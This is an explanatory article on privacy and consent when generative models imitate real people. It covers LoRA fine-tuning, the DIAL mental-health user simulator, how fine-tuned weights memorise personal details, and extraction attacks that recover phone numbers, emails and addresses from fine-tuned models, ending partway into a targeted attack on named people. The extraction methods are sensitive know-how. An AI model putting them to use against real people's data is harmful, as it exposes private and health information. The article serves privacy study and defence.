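# Privacy and consent when generative models imitate specific real people

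## How a model is made to imitate a real person

A person simulator is a generative model set up to produce what real people would say or do, using those people's own records. The model is usually a large language model, a program that has learned from a large body of text to predict how a passage continues. Companies and researchers build person simulators to test chatbots before release, answer surveys in place of respondents, give trainee therapists practice, and write in a busy person's style. The records used, such as chats, survey answers or medical notes, are called a history, and the real person being imitated is called the represented person.

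Conversation histories raise privacy concerns because they tend to contain things that people told one listener for one reason. They also raise a question of consent, since agreeing to talk to a service, or to let researchers read the conversation, is not the same as agreeing to let a machine continue it in your place. The seriousness of both problems depends a good deal on how the simulator works, especially on where the history ends up.

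"Digital twin" began in engineering as a name for the virtual counterpart of a physical system, and *TwinVoice* (2025), a benchmark for imitations of people, extends it to "virtual replicas of specific individuals". Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) define the term more narrowly in *Synthetic Personalities*. Their twin is built from rich data about one real person and must answer new questions as that person would, whereas a cruder "persona bot" is given a few demographic facts and represents a whole segment of the population. The name "twin" overstates the likeness, since they describe every twin as "by design a lossy representation".

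### Conditioning and fine-tuning

A developer can put a person's history into a language model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, or into its input, the text it receives each time someone uses it.

Conditioning means placing the person's history in the model's input, without changing its weights, and asking the model to answer the next question as that person would. The model imitates the person only while that text is in the input. Kinzinger and Hartmann describe twins of 1,052 Americans that J. S. Park and colleagues built this way from two-hour interviews, putting about 6,500 words of transcript per person directly into the prompt. Because inputs have a maximum length, developers often summarize a long history or use retrieval, in which software searches the history for passages relevant to the current question and inserts only those.

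Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, specific dataset. The developer gives the model a real conversation up to the point where the person replies, measures the probability the model assigned to the person's actual reply, and adjusts the weights to make that reply more probable. After thousands of these adjustments, the model's output reflects the habits of the people in the data, even when the input no longer includes their records.

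Adjusting every weight of a large model takes a lot of computing resources. *LoRA* (2021), short for low-rank adaptation, introduced the usual alternative, which is to freeze the original weights and train only a small set of added ones, called the adapter. Where a layer of the model multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W, the adapted layer multiplies it by W + sBA, where s is a fixed scaling factor and B and A are two thin matrices whose product has the same shape as W. If W has 8,192 rows and columns, it holds about 67 million numbers. An adapter of rank 8 (B has eight columns, A has eight rows) adds about 131,000. For GPT-3, the largest model in *LoRA*, the method can cut the number of trained weights by a factor of 10,000. The adapter is a separate file, which its owner can store, copy or swap without changing the base model.

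An adapter can be trained on data from one person or from many. Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026), in *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?*, compared several methods of personalization, including private adapters that hold 4.19 million numbers per user. Kinzinger and Hartmann point to Centaur, a model of human decision-making that its developers fine-tuned on the choices of more than 60,000 participants in psychology experiments. *On the Way to LLM Personalization* (2024) proposes training a user's adapter on that user's conversations in sequence, so that the developer can delete each conversation after training on it. Deleting the text does not remove whatever training has already stored in the adapter.

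Many simulators use both methods, fine-tuning on many people's data and then conditioning on one person's. The best-documented simulator built from the records of vulnerable people does this.

### DIAL, a simulator of people who use a mental-health chatbot

Ash is a mental-health support chatbot from Slingshot AI, a New York company. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes it as resting on a model trained on de-identified psychotherapy data, meaning data stripped of names and other direct identifiers. A company that runs such a product has to keep checking new versions, but testing them on users exposes people in distress to any flaws. In *DIAL* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2025), a team from Slingshot, the University of Cambridge and New York University instead built a simulator to take the users' side of the conversation.

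An ordinary model instructed to play a user imitates real users poorly. When researchers tried this with GPT-4o, the simulated users almost never got angry with the chatbot, and they agreed with it and resolved to change far more often than real users do. Testing a chatbot only on such cooperative users makes it look better than it is.

The team set the task up as predicting one message at a time:

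uₜ ~ πθ(uₜ | hₜ, c)

Here uₜ is the user's next message, hₜ is the conversation so far, including the chatbot's latest reply, and c is the context (background on the user). πθ is the simulator, a model with weights θ that assigns a probability to every possible next message. The "~" means the program draws uₜ according to those probabilities, so two runs from the same starting point can differ.

The context c contains the information about the person being imitated. It opens with instructions on how to behave as a user of the service. It then gives a profile with the user's demographics and their sign-up answers about their concerns and goals, themes that recur across months of use, summaries of earlier sessions, and the raw messages of recent ones. It also includes a summary of the session that the simulator is about to re-enact. The context is limited to 15,000 tokens (words or pieces of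 words), with priority given to recent material. Software assembles it automatically from the running product, and about 100,000 user profiles were available for training and evaluation.

That last summary, though described in an appendix, is important because it gives the simulator an outline of what the real person went on to talk about that day. Each simulated session is therefore a variation on a real one. When Zhu and colleagues mapped sessions by similarity of content, the fine-tuned simulator's sessions were close to the real sessions they came from, while the untrained models' sessions formed their own clusters.

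The team fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a model with 70 billion weights that Meta has made available for download, by training rank-8 LoRA adapters on 10,000, 40,000 and 160,000 sessions, with one pass over the data. The base simulator took only about 55 hours of processor time, or around seven hours on the team's eight high-end chips.

Fine-tuning fixed the excessive agreeableness but made the simulator rely too much on common phrases. Among real users, 96.5% of the three-word sequences in a session are distinct, compared with 86.7% for the simulator trained on 160,000 sessions. To address this, the team used Direct Iterative Adversarial Learning (DIAL). They trained a second, smaller model, the discriminator, to estimate after each user message the probability that the session is real. Each simulated message's score is the change it causes in the log-odds that the session is real. The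 score is positive if the message makes the session look more real and negative if it makes the session look less real.

The team took the two worst messages in a session and had the simulator generate eight alternatives for each. They paired each original with its best alternative, and kept the pair only if the alternative scored above zero and the original scored below zero. They then trained the simulator on these pairs with direct preference optimization, which raised the probability of the better message relative to the worse one. Finally, they trained a new discriminator on the improved simulator and repeated the process, for three rounds in total.

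| Version of the simulator | Annotators picked the real session | Correlation with real failure rates | Divergence in types of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 67% | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| After one round | 64% | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| After two rounds | 56% | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| After three rounds | 55% | 0.78 | 0.15 |

The first column of results comes from a kind of Turing test. Annotators saw a real and a simulated session side by side and had two minutes to say which was real, so guessing would give 50%. The annotators were four members of the team who already knew the simulators' quirks, which makes them harder to fool than strangers. But there were only 100 judgments per version, which leaves a margin of about ten points either way, so the fall from 67% to 55% is only suggestive. The discriminators, which had more examples, still did better than chance after the third round. Ten turns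 into a conversation, the correlation between the discriminator's output and the truth had dropped from 0.80 to 0.34.

Zhu and colleagues ran 14 chatbot configurations against the simulator and tested whether those that failed more often with real users also failed more often with simulated ones. Failures included dismissing a user's distress, repeating itself, or leaving out crisis resources when suicide came up. The correlation of 0.82 is strong, though with 14 data points the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.94. The failure counts are also rough, because GPT-5 made them and a human reviewer agreed with only 45% of the failures it flagged. Llama without any fine-tuning reached a correlation of 0.63, higher than the fine-tuned simulator before the loop.

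The team compared the simulator with one live experiment. Slingshot had trained three chatbot models on data from the simulator, hoping to reduce failures, and had then tried them on real users. When the team replicated that test in the simulator, all three models showed more failures. Among real users, the failure rate rose clearly for one model (from 2.71% to 3.56% of messages), rose slightly for another, and fell slightly for the third. The paper describes the trends as consistent across all three models, but its own figures for the third do not support this. Real users still encountered the worse chatbot in this experiment.

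Everyone whose sessions went into DIAL had opted in, during sign-up, to research use of their de-identified data. Scripts then removed names, phone numbers, email addresses and other identifiers, and the ethics board at NYU's medical school approved the study. The team published its code but withheld the transcripts because they were sensitive. These scripts are good at removing things with a recognisable form. Stamatis and colleagues, who audited 20,000 Ash conversations from users who had also opted into research sharing, describe one user who had a private code of shapes and colours for self-harm and how close it was, which no list of identifiers would contain. They also caution that people who opt in may differ from other users in distress or trust. A simulator that imitates them may differ in the same ways.

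### Imitating users in general and imitating one person

DIAL's tests measure whether simulated sessions, taken together, resemble real ones and cause chatbots to fail at the same rate. One adapter serves all users, and no test checked whether the system could pass for a particular Ash user among that person's friends. In that sense DIAL is not a digital twin. But because every simulated session starts from the profile, summaries and messages of a single real person, DIAL handles personal histories much as a twin does for privacy purposes, whatever its developers are trying to measure.

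In *Language-Based Digital Twins for Elderly Cognitive Assistance*, Hosseini, Mahoor and Dodge (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini to answer as five specific participants in a clinical trial, aged 77 to 83, who had scored between 19 and 29 on a 30-point test of cognition. The prompt contained the participant's ID, age, gender and interview date, and the training text included markers for the pauses and tempo of each person's speech. They then used a classifier to identify which of the five had produced an answer. It was right 49% of the time on the participants' real answers, 44% on the twins' answers, and 20% on answers from the unmodified model, which is the rate expected from guessing. So the twins reproduced most of what allowed the classifier to tell these people apart, although five people is a very small sample.

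### Other designs built from health and therapy data

In *PersonaTwin*, Chen, Lalor and colleagues (2025) made twins of more than 8,500 survey respondents by conditioning alone. They sorted each person's de-identified data into demographic, behavioural and psychological tiers, then used a template to turn each tier into prose for the prompt, with phrases such as "Because the person has high anxiety". The design also updates the twin as the person says more. If someone who once denied smoking later mentions the occasional cigarette, the newer statement takes precedence, and the older one stays in the file, tagged "possible past data".

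To test the twins, the team compared generated answers with real ones on four open questions about health, such as what makes the person anxious at the doctor's. With GPT-4o, the profile alone made almost no difference. On the question about medical knowledge, similarity to the person's real answer on one standard measure was 0.29 with the profile and 0.30 without it. Adding the person's answers to the other three questions raised it to 0.34, but doing so did not help on the anxiety question. People's own words seem to improve the imitation more than facts about them do, so twins built only from the less sensitive facts may be less accurate.

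*SimAI* (Li, Narang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a less direct record of patients, 516 psychotherapy case reports from a medical journal, which GPT-5 expanded into 3,096 patient profiles. One model, the Observer, turns each profile into a diagram of how the patient's thoughts, feelings and behaviour affect one another, such as fear making it hard to concentrate. A second model, the Actor, uses the diagram to produce the patient's side of a therapy conversation. The Observer then tries to reconstruct the diagram from the conversation alone, and training favours conversations that let it do so. The Actor's first training transcripts were conversations between two models, so no real chats were used.

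Thirty mental-health professionals and trainees interviewed the simulated patients and rated their authenticity at 4.6 out of 5, higher than that of three rival simulators, but found them less consistent in their role than the best of the rivals. *SimAI* is a borderline person simulator because the records are a clinician's write-up and the profiles are variations on it, though each profile is derived from a real patient. Li and colleagues are seeking permission from the journal publisher before they release the data.

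Clinical twins forecast how a patient's body will change, rather than what the patient would say. *EHR-MPC* (2026) trains a model on electronic health records to predict how a sepsis patient would respond to different treatments, for example over the next 24 hours. *TwinWeaver* (2026) turns a cancer patient's history, including lab values, into a visit-by-visit account in sentences for a language model to read. The example printed in the paper uses an invented patient to protect privacy.

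Survey twins answer questionnaires for market researchers and social scientists, and their accuracy varies considerably. Kinzinger and Hartmann built their twins from an existing German household panel to show that firms could build them from customer data they already hold. Simile, which sells synthetic respondents, raised $100 million in February 2026.

Work proxies write on their owner's behalf. *Small Is Enough* (2026) describes a similar system, which stores a LoRA adapter for each user, trained on pairs of the user's original text and a machine-styled version, and uses it to turn AI-edited prose back into the user's style. The person imitated by a work proxy is usually also the customer, which removes part of the consent problem, but not for correspondents whose messages may be in the same mailbox. Chatbots of the dead use messages and recordings left by people who can no longer be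 asked for consent. Role-play of public figures can use published material. Chen and colleagues, for example, mention Character-LLM, which gathers online records and stories about historical or fictional figures.

### Where the data can escape

Fine-tuned weights are the least visible place where personal data can be stored. A model can memorize details of particular training records along with the general patterns, and someone who can query or inspect the model may try to extract those details. DIAL's adapter mixes the sessions of a great many users, whereas a private adapter concentrates on one user. Either adapter is a compact file that someone could carry away on a memory stick.

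The input exposes a person's history more directly, because it contains that history as readable text. Each simulated session in DIAL needs a context, which can include up to 15,000 tokens of someone's therapy-like conversations. Anyone who can see the prompts, or trick the simulator into repeating them, can read those conversations. Evaluation creates further copies. Zhu and colleagues ran real de-identified sessions through OpenAI's models to count failures and compare sessions, and they checked their failure counter on 100 real sessions with models from Anthropic and Google as well.

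A model's outputs can reveal information about a person even when they copy none of that person's sentences. Hosseini and colleagues trained a separate model to estimate a participant's cognitive test score from an answer, the question and some background data. Its estimates were off by about one point or less for both the twins' answers and the participants' real answers, compared with 3.5 to 5 points for the unmodified model's answers. The estimator had learned from these same five people, so a stranger could not easily do the same. Still, the twins' invented sentences carried information about how impaired each person was, and publishing such sentences as harmless synthetic data would disclose it.

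Once a simulator exists, it can also be used to train other models. Slingshot used its simulator to produce training data for chatbots as well as to test them. Chen and colleagues trained a text classifier on their twins' answers, and it performed reasonably close to one trained on the real respondents' answers (0.61 to 0.64 against 0.71 on a standard accuracy score). Zhu and colleagues warn that realistic user simulators could help someone train systems for engagement at the expense of well-being, or manipulate vulnerable people. Anyone with the simulator and a stock of contexts could do this without collecting anything new from the users.

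## How fine-tuning stores a person's words

The quantity that fine-tuning lowers is called the loss. For a message made of the tokens x₁ to xₙ, it is

L(θ) = −Σₜ log₂ pθ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where pθ is the probability that a model with weights θ gives to each token after reading the ones before it. A token that the model rates at one chance in two adds one bit to the loss. A token that it rates at one chance in a million adds about 20.

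Training can lower this number in two ways. The model can learn patterns that help with everyone's messages, such as how people describe a bad night's sleep, or it can store what one person wrote. Savine (2024) points out in *AI Safety* that the best solution in theory is to memorize the next token after every passage in the training data. The enormous datasets used in a model's initial training largely prevent this, but a fine-tuning dataset is far smaller, and developers often train on it several times.

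Suppose a user writes, "My sister Ottilie drove me to the clinic in Wrexham." General patterns make "sister" and "drove me to" fairly easy to predict, but not "Ottilie" or "Wrexham". Once the model has learned the ordinary words, most of the remaining loss comes from these two names, which are also the words that would identify the user. The model can reduce that loss only by storing the names.

*TRAP* (Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that memorization keeps growing well after the model has stopped improving on text held back from training. Memorization is greater with small datasets, higher learning rates (larger adjustments at each step) and harder tasks. A developer can prevent much of it by stopping training when the error on the held-back text is lowest. But that stopping point depends on the average error, so it helps least with rare, unpredictable details inside otherwise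 predictable text.

### Measuring what a model has stored

Verbatim memorization means that a model can reproduce a training record word for word. To test for it, researchers usually give the model the start of a record and let it continue by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. If every correct token has a probability above 0.5, the model will reproduce the record, because no other token can be more probable. Xu, Hong and colleagues show in *How LoRA Remembers?* (2026) that a low average loss does not guarantee this, since one badly predicted token can make the rest of the output diverge from the record.

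The test can also miss disclosures. One case report in Savine's study ended with "maternal nimesulide use". A continuation ending in "maternal nimesulide intake" scored 85%, and one ending in "maternal use of nimesulide" scored 54%, although all three reveal the same drug.

Membership inference means deciding whether a given record was in the training data. Savine compared the probability the model gave a record before and after fine-tuning, since a large rise suggests that the record was used. The usual score is the AUC, the chance that the method ranks a random training record above a random unseen one, so guessing gives 0.5. For a mental-health chatbot, membership alone is sensitive because it shows that someone used the service.

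Exposure, which *The Secret Sharer* (2018) introduced, measures partial memorization. A researcher plants a made-up secret (a "canary") in the training data, then ranks it against all the other possible secrets by the probability that the trained model gives each one:

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the true secret)

A six-digit code has one million candidates. If the true code ranks first, its exposure is log₂ 1,000,000 − log₂ 1, or about 20 bits. If it ranks thousandth, its exposure is about 10 bits. With no memorization, the code would rank about halfway down on average, which gives an exposure of about 1, as Jagielski (2023) explains in *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure*. High exposure does not mean the model will produce the secret, because text outside the candidate list can be more probable than even the top-ranked code. The maximum exposure depends on the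 number of candidates, and for a four-digit code it is 13.29 bits.

### What makes a model store more

Repetition strongly affects memorization. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) inserted random eight-digit identifiers, each containing 26.4 bits of information, into a dataset and trained a rank-4 adapter on it for three passes.

| Times the identifier appeared in the dataset | Bits stored, out of 26.4 | Typical chance of generating it in one try |
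|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 1 in 4 million |
| 4 | 18.9 | 1 in 180 |
| 16 | 23.8 | 1 in 6 |

The last column is derived from the bits still missing. In therapy-like conversations, a partner's name or a medication may come up in session after session, so the data contain this kind of repetition without anyone adding it deliberately.

Still, the number of times a text appears in the training data is not enough to predict how strongly a model stores it. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) planted four-digit codes in customer queries to a bank and fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, a model with about 20 billion weights. When every code appeared four times, the median exposure was 3.36. When the data also contained codes that appeared more often, the median for those appearing four times rose to 13.29, the maximum. Timing also mattered, and its effect depended on the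 learning rate. With a constant rate, moving a code's eight appearances from the first fifth of training to the last fifth raised its median exposure from 3.68 to 13.29. With a rate that shrank during training, the same move lowered it from 8.76 to 1.32. Zhu and colleagues trained DIAL's base simulator at a constant rate, so the sessions it processed last may have left the strongest traces.

Memorization also depends on the number of training passes and how the examples are packed. In *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026), LoRA adapters trained for 20 passes memorized a substantial amount, but joining many examples into long sequences reduced this sharply. DIAL makes only one pass over its sessions, which should limit memorization, although the model still sees a detail several times if it recurs across a user's sessions.

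Some parts of a model memorize more of the fine-tuning text than others. Savine fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on about 3,000 short passages from medical reports on drug side effects. He attached adapters to one kind of matrix at a time in the model's attention layers, which use earlier words to interpret the current one. Query and key matrices determine which earlier words the model uses, while value and output matrices carry the information forward. At rank 1, membership inference reached an AUC of 0.68 with adapters on the query or key matrices, 0.77 on the output matrices and 0.80 on the value matrices. Savine notes that the matrices that memorize most also tend to contribute most to task performance, so leaving them out would likely reduce performance.

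Tan and colleagues compared attention layers with MLP layers, which process each position in the text separately. Adapters on MLP layers stored 1.5 times as much as adapters of about the same size on attention layers, and more than four times as much in one pretrained model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. DIAL's adapter covers both types of layer.

A higher rank gives an adapter more capacity to memorize, which matters most when the training data would fill that capacity. Xu and colleagues trained adapters to memorize a phone book of names and numbers, and the share that Qwen3-8B recalled exactly rose from 2% at rank 1 to 56% at rank 8 and 100% at rank 64. The effect is weaker in ordinary fine-tuning. Savine's membership inference improved with rank only up to about 50. When Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues raised the rank from 8 to 64 in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language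 Models* (2026), one test extracted the same total number of names, but the number of distinct names rose from 17 to 23.

How much a model stores also depends on the type of training. Tan and colleagues compared ordinary fine-tuning with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model generates its own answers and is rewarded for correct ones. At the same accuracy on addition problems, ordinary fine-tuning stored about 193 bits specific to its 2,000 training examples, and GRPO stored about 57. GRPO stored none of the planted secrets, because the model rarely or never generated them and so was almost never rewarded for them. DIAL's refinement rounds also train on messages that the simulator generated, so they may add less personal detail than the initial fine-tuning did, though Tan and colleagues did not test that method.

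### LoRA compared with full fine-tuning

The most reassuring evidence about adapters comes from Wang and Li's *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025). They fine-tuned four sizes of GPT-2 on scientific papers, drew 1,000 samples from each model and ran plagiarism-detection software on the output. With full fine-tuning, plagiarism grew with model size and with repetition in the data. When each document appeared 20 times, the rate of paraphrased plagiarism passed 50%. With LoRA, plagiarism of every type stayed near zero at all model sizes and levels of repetition.

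Wang and Li also used a looser test, which scored each sample by how close its meaning was to that of the nearest training document. A score above 0.8 usually indicates a strong match, but samples from LoRA models clustered around 0.4 to 0.5, even with the most repetitive data. Wang and Li then used LoRA to fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B on patient-doctor conversations, which are more like a chatbot's records, and fewer than five samples from the fine-tuned models scored above 0.8.

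Other tests do find memorization in adapters. Savine repeated one medical sentence 16 times in the training data and trained a rank-1 adapter with only 262,144 weights, on the output matrices alone. Given the first half of the sentence, the model completed the remaining 26 tokens exactly when set to choose almost only the most probable tokens. At more random settings, it departed from the original after six tokens.

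Much of the disagreement comes from differences between the tests. Wang and Li gave the model no part of any training record, so they measured how often it produces training text unprompted. Savine gave the model half of a record that he had deliberately repeated. An adapter can pass Wang and Li's test and still fail Savine's. Even on Wang and Li's test, finding no copies in 1,000 samples is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%. At that rate, a simulator would produce about 3,000 copies per million messages. Wang and Li acknowledge that stronger attacks might recover more.

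The choice of metric can reverse a ranking of fine-tuning methods. Earlier research that Wang and Li discuss used exposure and membership inference, and found that training only a model's final part caused the most memorization of any method. Under the plagiarism test, that approach scored near zero, as did LoRA.

Training choices explain some of the rest. Wang and Li put their adapters only on attention layers, where Tan and colleagues found the least storage. *Evaluating Memorization in Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning*, a 2025 workshop abstract, also reports that LoRA-like methods are safer than standard fine-tuning but that certain design choices unexpectedly increase memorization.

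LoRA's privacy advantage seems to come mainly from training few weights. In a small model with 2.2 million weights, Tan and colleagues found that a rank-16 adapter stored 86% as much per trained weight as full fine-tuning. A large adapter trained for a long time on a small dataset could therefore still store a good deal of it.

### Details in the input and details to predict

Developers commonly compute the loss only on the message that the model must predict, so the model is not penalized for failing to predict the input before it. The input still influences how the weights change.

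Schwarzschild and colleagues tested whether a model stores a customer's code differently when the code also appears in the input. They trained one model on bank data with the code in both the input and the answer, and another with the code blacked out in the input, so that the model had to produce it from the rest of the query. They tested both models with the code hidden. Codes that had been visible in training had a median exposure below 1.2 after 64 appearances, while blacked-out codes reached the maximum of 13.29 by 16 appearances. The model trained with visible codes had learned to copy them from the input. When the researchers substituted a different code there, it reproduced the new one every time.

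DIAL's loss covers the user's message. If the same pattern holds, the model is likely to copy details already in the profile or session summaries, while a disclosure that first appears in the message is more likely to enter the weights. Including the summary of the session being re-enacted makes the input more revealing but may leave less for the adapter to store.

Szep and colleagues studied details that appear only in the input. They fine-tuned models with rank-8 adapters on 26,306 German hospital discharge summaries to write the follow-up plan. They masked names in the plans, so no correct answer contained one. They then gave each model the 50 tokens before a name in the records, and in a stronger version of the test, also the name's first letter.

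In one run of the stronger test, Llama 3.2 1B completed 91 names correctly after fine-tuning, up from 25 before. But the average over five runs was 46, and the number of different names went from 15 before fine-tuning to an average of 14 afterwards. The original model had presumably guessed its 15 from the first letter and the context. For Llama 3.1 8B, correct completions fell from 83 to 48. On synthetic financial documents, the success rate without the first letter rose only from 10.0% to 11.3%.

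The clearest sign of storage was that the fine-tuned 1B model gave the names in the records higher probabilities overall, although some of that could come from learning how German discharge letters are written. Szep and colleagues do not state whether their loss excluded the input. If it did not, the names were prediction targets. Their study gives good reason not to assume that details that appear only in the input leave no trace, but it shows only a small and inconsistent increase in what the models reveal. Restricting the loss to responses reduces near-verbatim leakage of inputs but does not remove the risk, according to *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026).

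### How much DIAL's adapter could hold

Tan and colleagues measured the capacity of adapters with a method from *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025). They trained adapters on sequences of random tokens, which contain no patterns to learn, so any improvement in prediction must come from storage. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a set of 2,048, which takes 704 bits to encode. If the trained model can encode a sequence in only 300 bits, it has stored the other 404. The researchers added up the stored bits across the dataset and enlarged the dataset until the total stopped growing.

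Morris and colleagues estimated that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per weight. Tan and colleagues later measured 3.95 bits per weight for full fine-tuning of their 2.2-million-weight model, and 2.0 to 3.4 for LoRA adapters on the same model. Rank-1 adapters on pretrained models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per weight.

These figures allow a rough calculation for DIAL. An adapter of rank r on a matrix with d_in columns and d_out rows has r(d_in + d_out) weights. Zhu and colleagues used rank 8 on all the linear layers of Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 blocks of seven such matrices. The rows and columns of the matrices in each block add up to 161,792.

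- Trained weights: 8 × 161,792 × 80 ≈ 103.5 million
- Capacity at 2.0 to 3.4 bits per weight: 207 to 352 million bits, or 26 to 44 megabytes
- Share for each of 100,000 people: 2,070 to 3,520 bits, or about 260 to 440 bytes

As plain text, 260 to 440 bytes is the length of two or three text messages.

This ceiling is extrapolated from smaller models. The largest model that Tan and colleagues measured is about a fiftieth the size of DIAL's, and capacity per weight may differ in larger ones. Tan and colleagues also trained for up to 256,000 steps on data designed to fill the adapter, whereas Zhu and colleagues made one pass over real conversations, much of which consists of patterns that users share. The adapter therefore probably stores far fewer individual details than the ceiling allows. The ceiling could be somewhat higher, because the measured capacities were still rising when training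 stopped. Real text is also easier to compress than random tokens, so the same number of bits can cover more words.

The calculation concerns how much information the weights could contain. An attacker may be able to recover only a small part of that information, so the calculation does not estimate leakage.

The average also doesn't show how unevenly capacity is divided among users. It would be the same if 1% of them took up half of the capacity, which would give each of them 13 to 22 kilobytes, or several pages of text. People with long histories and unusual, recurring details are most likely to have such large shares. Even an average share may be enough for serious harm, since it has room for at least 78 eight-digit identifiers at 26.4 bits each.

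All of a private adapter's capacity is available for one person. At the same rates, the 4.19 million numbers in each adapter that Sui and colleagues tested can store 1.0 to 1.8 megabytes about that person. That is roughly 4,000 times the average share in DIAL, and as much plain text as a long novel.

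## Extraction attacks on fine-tuned models

Attacks that recover training records from a fine-tuned model differ mainly in the access they require. Some need only the model's output text, while others need the probability of each token, a copy of the weights, or the ability to insert examples into the training data.

A high success rate can mislead in two ways. First, any genuine record counts as a success in an untargeted attack, even if the attacker can't tell whose it is, while a targeted attack has to connect a detail to a particular person. Second, correct guesses count as successes. Many email addresses can be guessed from the owner's name, so a model that never saw the records will get some of them right. The increase in success rate over the same model before fine-tuning is a better measure of what fine-tuning leaked, but not every experiment reports it.

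### Text output alone

In *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025) used LoRA to fine-tune two small models on public staff emails from Enron, the bankrupt energy company. Their training set mixed 14,500 ordinary emails with 2,000 target emails, each containing a phone number. Half of the targets appeared once and the rest two to five times. The attacker gave the model the text before a phone number and took the most probable continuation. An extraction counted as successful only if every digit was correct.

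| Phone numbers recovered when the email appeared | once | twice | 3 times | 4 times | 5 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 33.5% | 37.6% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 73.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 44.8% | 60.8% | 87.6% | 90.0% | 94.4% |

The extraction rates for fine-tuning data that appears only once are surprisingly high compared with those from initial training. For models that had Enron email addresses in their initial training data, *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) reports that only 3 of the 1,806 addresses that appeared once were recovered, and about one in four of those that appeared 50 times or more. Phone numbers should also be harder to extract than email addresses. *PII-Scope* (2024) found lower recovery rates for them, partly because a phone number has no connection to its owner's name.

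The attacker in this experiment already had the text of the email up to the number. A number in someone's signature may also recur in other messages, so it may appear more than once in the data even if the email appears only once. And because the Enron emails have been public for years, the models may have been trained on some of these numbers before fine-tuning. The rates in the table don't subtract what the models could already produce without fine-tuning.

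An attacker who has no part of any training record, and knows nothing about the people whose text is in the data, can still extract a small share of it by asking for material by topic. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, the attacker requested questions on about 400 topics in mathematics and coding and collected an average of about 100 responses per topic. Four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 5,040 examples, reproduced between 1.2% and 2.4% of their training questions almost word for word, compared with about 0.5% or less before fine-tuning.

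### Token probabilities

Some services return the probabilities of the most likely next tokens along with the text. This lets an attacker score answers that the model would not normally produce. In *Differentiation-Based Extraction of Proprietary Data from Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that 13 of the 14 providers they looked at offered this information or planned to.

Li, Wu and colleagues first tried a simple attack on Llama-2-7B, which they had fine-tuned on pairs of instructions and responses. They gave the model 10,000 of the instructions and compared its answers with the responses in the training data. None matched exactly. But when they supplied the correct text up to each point and asked only for the next token, the model was right 83% of the time, in a sample of 100. They conclude that the model retained its training data and that one early wrong word made the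 rest of the answer diverge. The 83% does not prove this, since any competent language model predicts many next tokens correctly in text it has never seen.

The differentiated data extraction (DDE) attack looks for places where a fine-tuned model's answer may have gone wrong. At each token to which the model gave a fairly low probability, it substitutes the model's second choice and lets the model continue from there. It does the same with a base model without the fine-tuning. Of the fine-tuned model's answers, it keeps the one closest to the base model's answers and the one least like the rest. The first may capture material that the fine-tuned model learned only weakly, and the second may capture material that it learned thoroughly.

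The improvement was modest. Average word overlap with the real response, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.65 to 0.68 for code and from 0.39 to 0.45 for mathematics. Some of that overlap must come from the model's competence, because there are a limited number of sensible ways to write a stopwatch program. The attack worked nearly as well with an unrelated base model as with the right one. *Stealing supervised fine tuning samples* (Pi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses the base model more directly. Its method amplifies the difference between the base and fine-tuned models' predictions at every token, then chooses the candidate on which the models' losses differ most in relative terms. The paper reports better extraction than earlier methods on data from several fields.

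Li, Wu and colleagues also ran DDE in reverse, trying to recover the instruction from the response. This was harder, and the similarity scores fell to 0.43 for code and 0.23 for mathematics. In an ordinary chatbot, the user's words are the instruction, but a person simulator is trained to produce those words as the response, so the easier attack, which recovers responses from instructions, exposes the person's words.

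An attacker can also use the model's probabilities to decide which guesses to believe. Al Sahili and colleagues found that the model's probability for a phone number separated correct extractions from wrong ones with an AUC of about 0.91 in both models tested. More elaborate scores did little better.

### COVA, an attack on a named person

*Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) describes the most relevant experiment for conversation histories. Furukawa and Oprea wanted to isolate the leakage that fine-tuning causes, which is difficult with public records that a model may have already seen. They therefore assigned real medical and legal questions from Reddit to invented people, matching details such as age, gender and smoking habits. Each invented person had a made-up name, date of birth, email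 address and home address, among other things.

A language model then extended each exchange with requests that call for these details, such as help with an email to the user's doctor. The average person appeared in about 2.7 medical conversations or 2.5 legal ones. Furukawa and Oprea made sure the assistant's replies contained the personal details, because the fine-tuned model learns to predict those replies. They fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen2.5-7B and used the version from the fifth pass over the data, which had the lowest error on held-back conversations.

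The attacker can see token probabilities but has neither the weights nor the base model. They know the target's name and want the person's city, email address or date of birth. Beyond the name, Furukawa and Oprea tested several levels of knowledge:

- nothing else
- background such as age, gender, race or profession
- a few keywords about the medical or legal problem
- a summary of the problem in one or two sentences
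- the subject and format of the training data, but nothing about this person
- the person's actual record with the identifying details removed

#### How the search works

Standard search methods are poor at finding an exact date or address because they discard unlikely beginnings early. After "12/", for example, a model may assign a higher probability to "1" than to "3", even though the complete date 12/31 is more probable than 12/11. A method that drops "12/3" at that point cannot find 12/31.

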